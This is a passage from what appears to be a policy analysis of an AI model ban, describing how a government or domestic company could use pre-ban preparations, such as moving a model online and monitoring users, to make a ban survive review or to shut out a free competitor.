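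A government that expected this result could prepare for it. If the domestic company moved its model online and monitored its users before the ban, the two models would no longer pose the same risk, and the ban might well survive review. That could be a real improvement in safety or a way to clear the market of a free competitor, and reviewers would see the same facts in both cases. Even a poorly prepared ban could last for weeks before the technical body's conclusions persuaded the government to lift it. By then, customers might have signed contracts with the domestic company, which the clause as drafted would leave in place.
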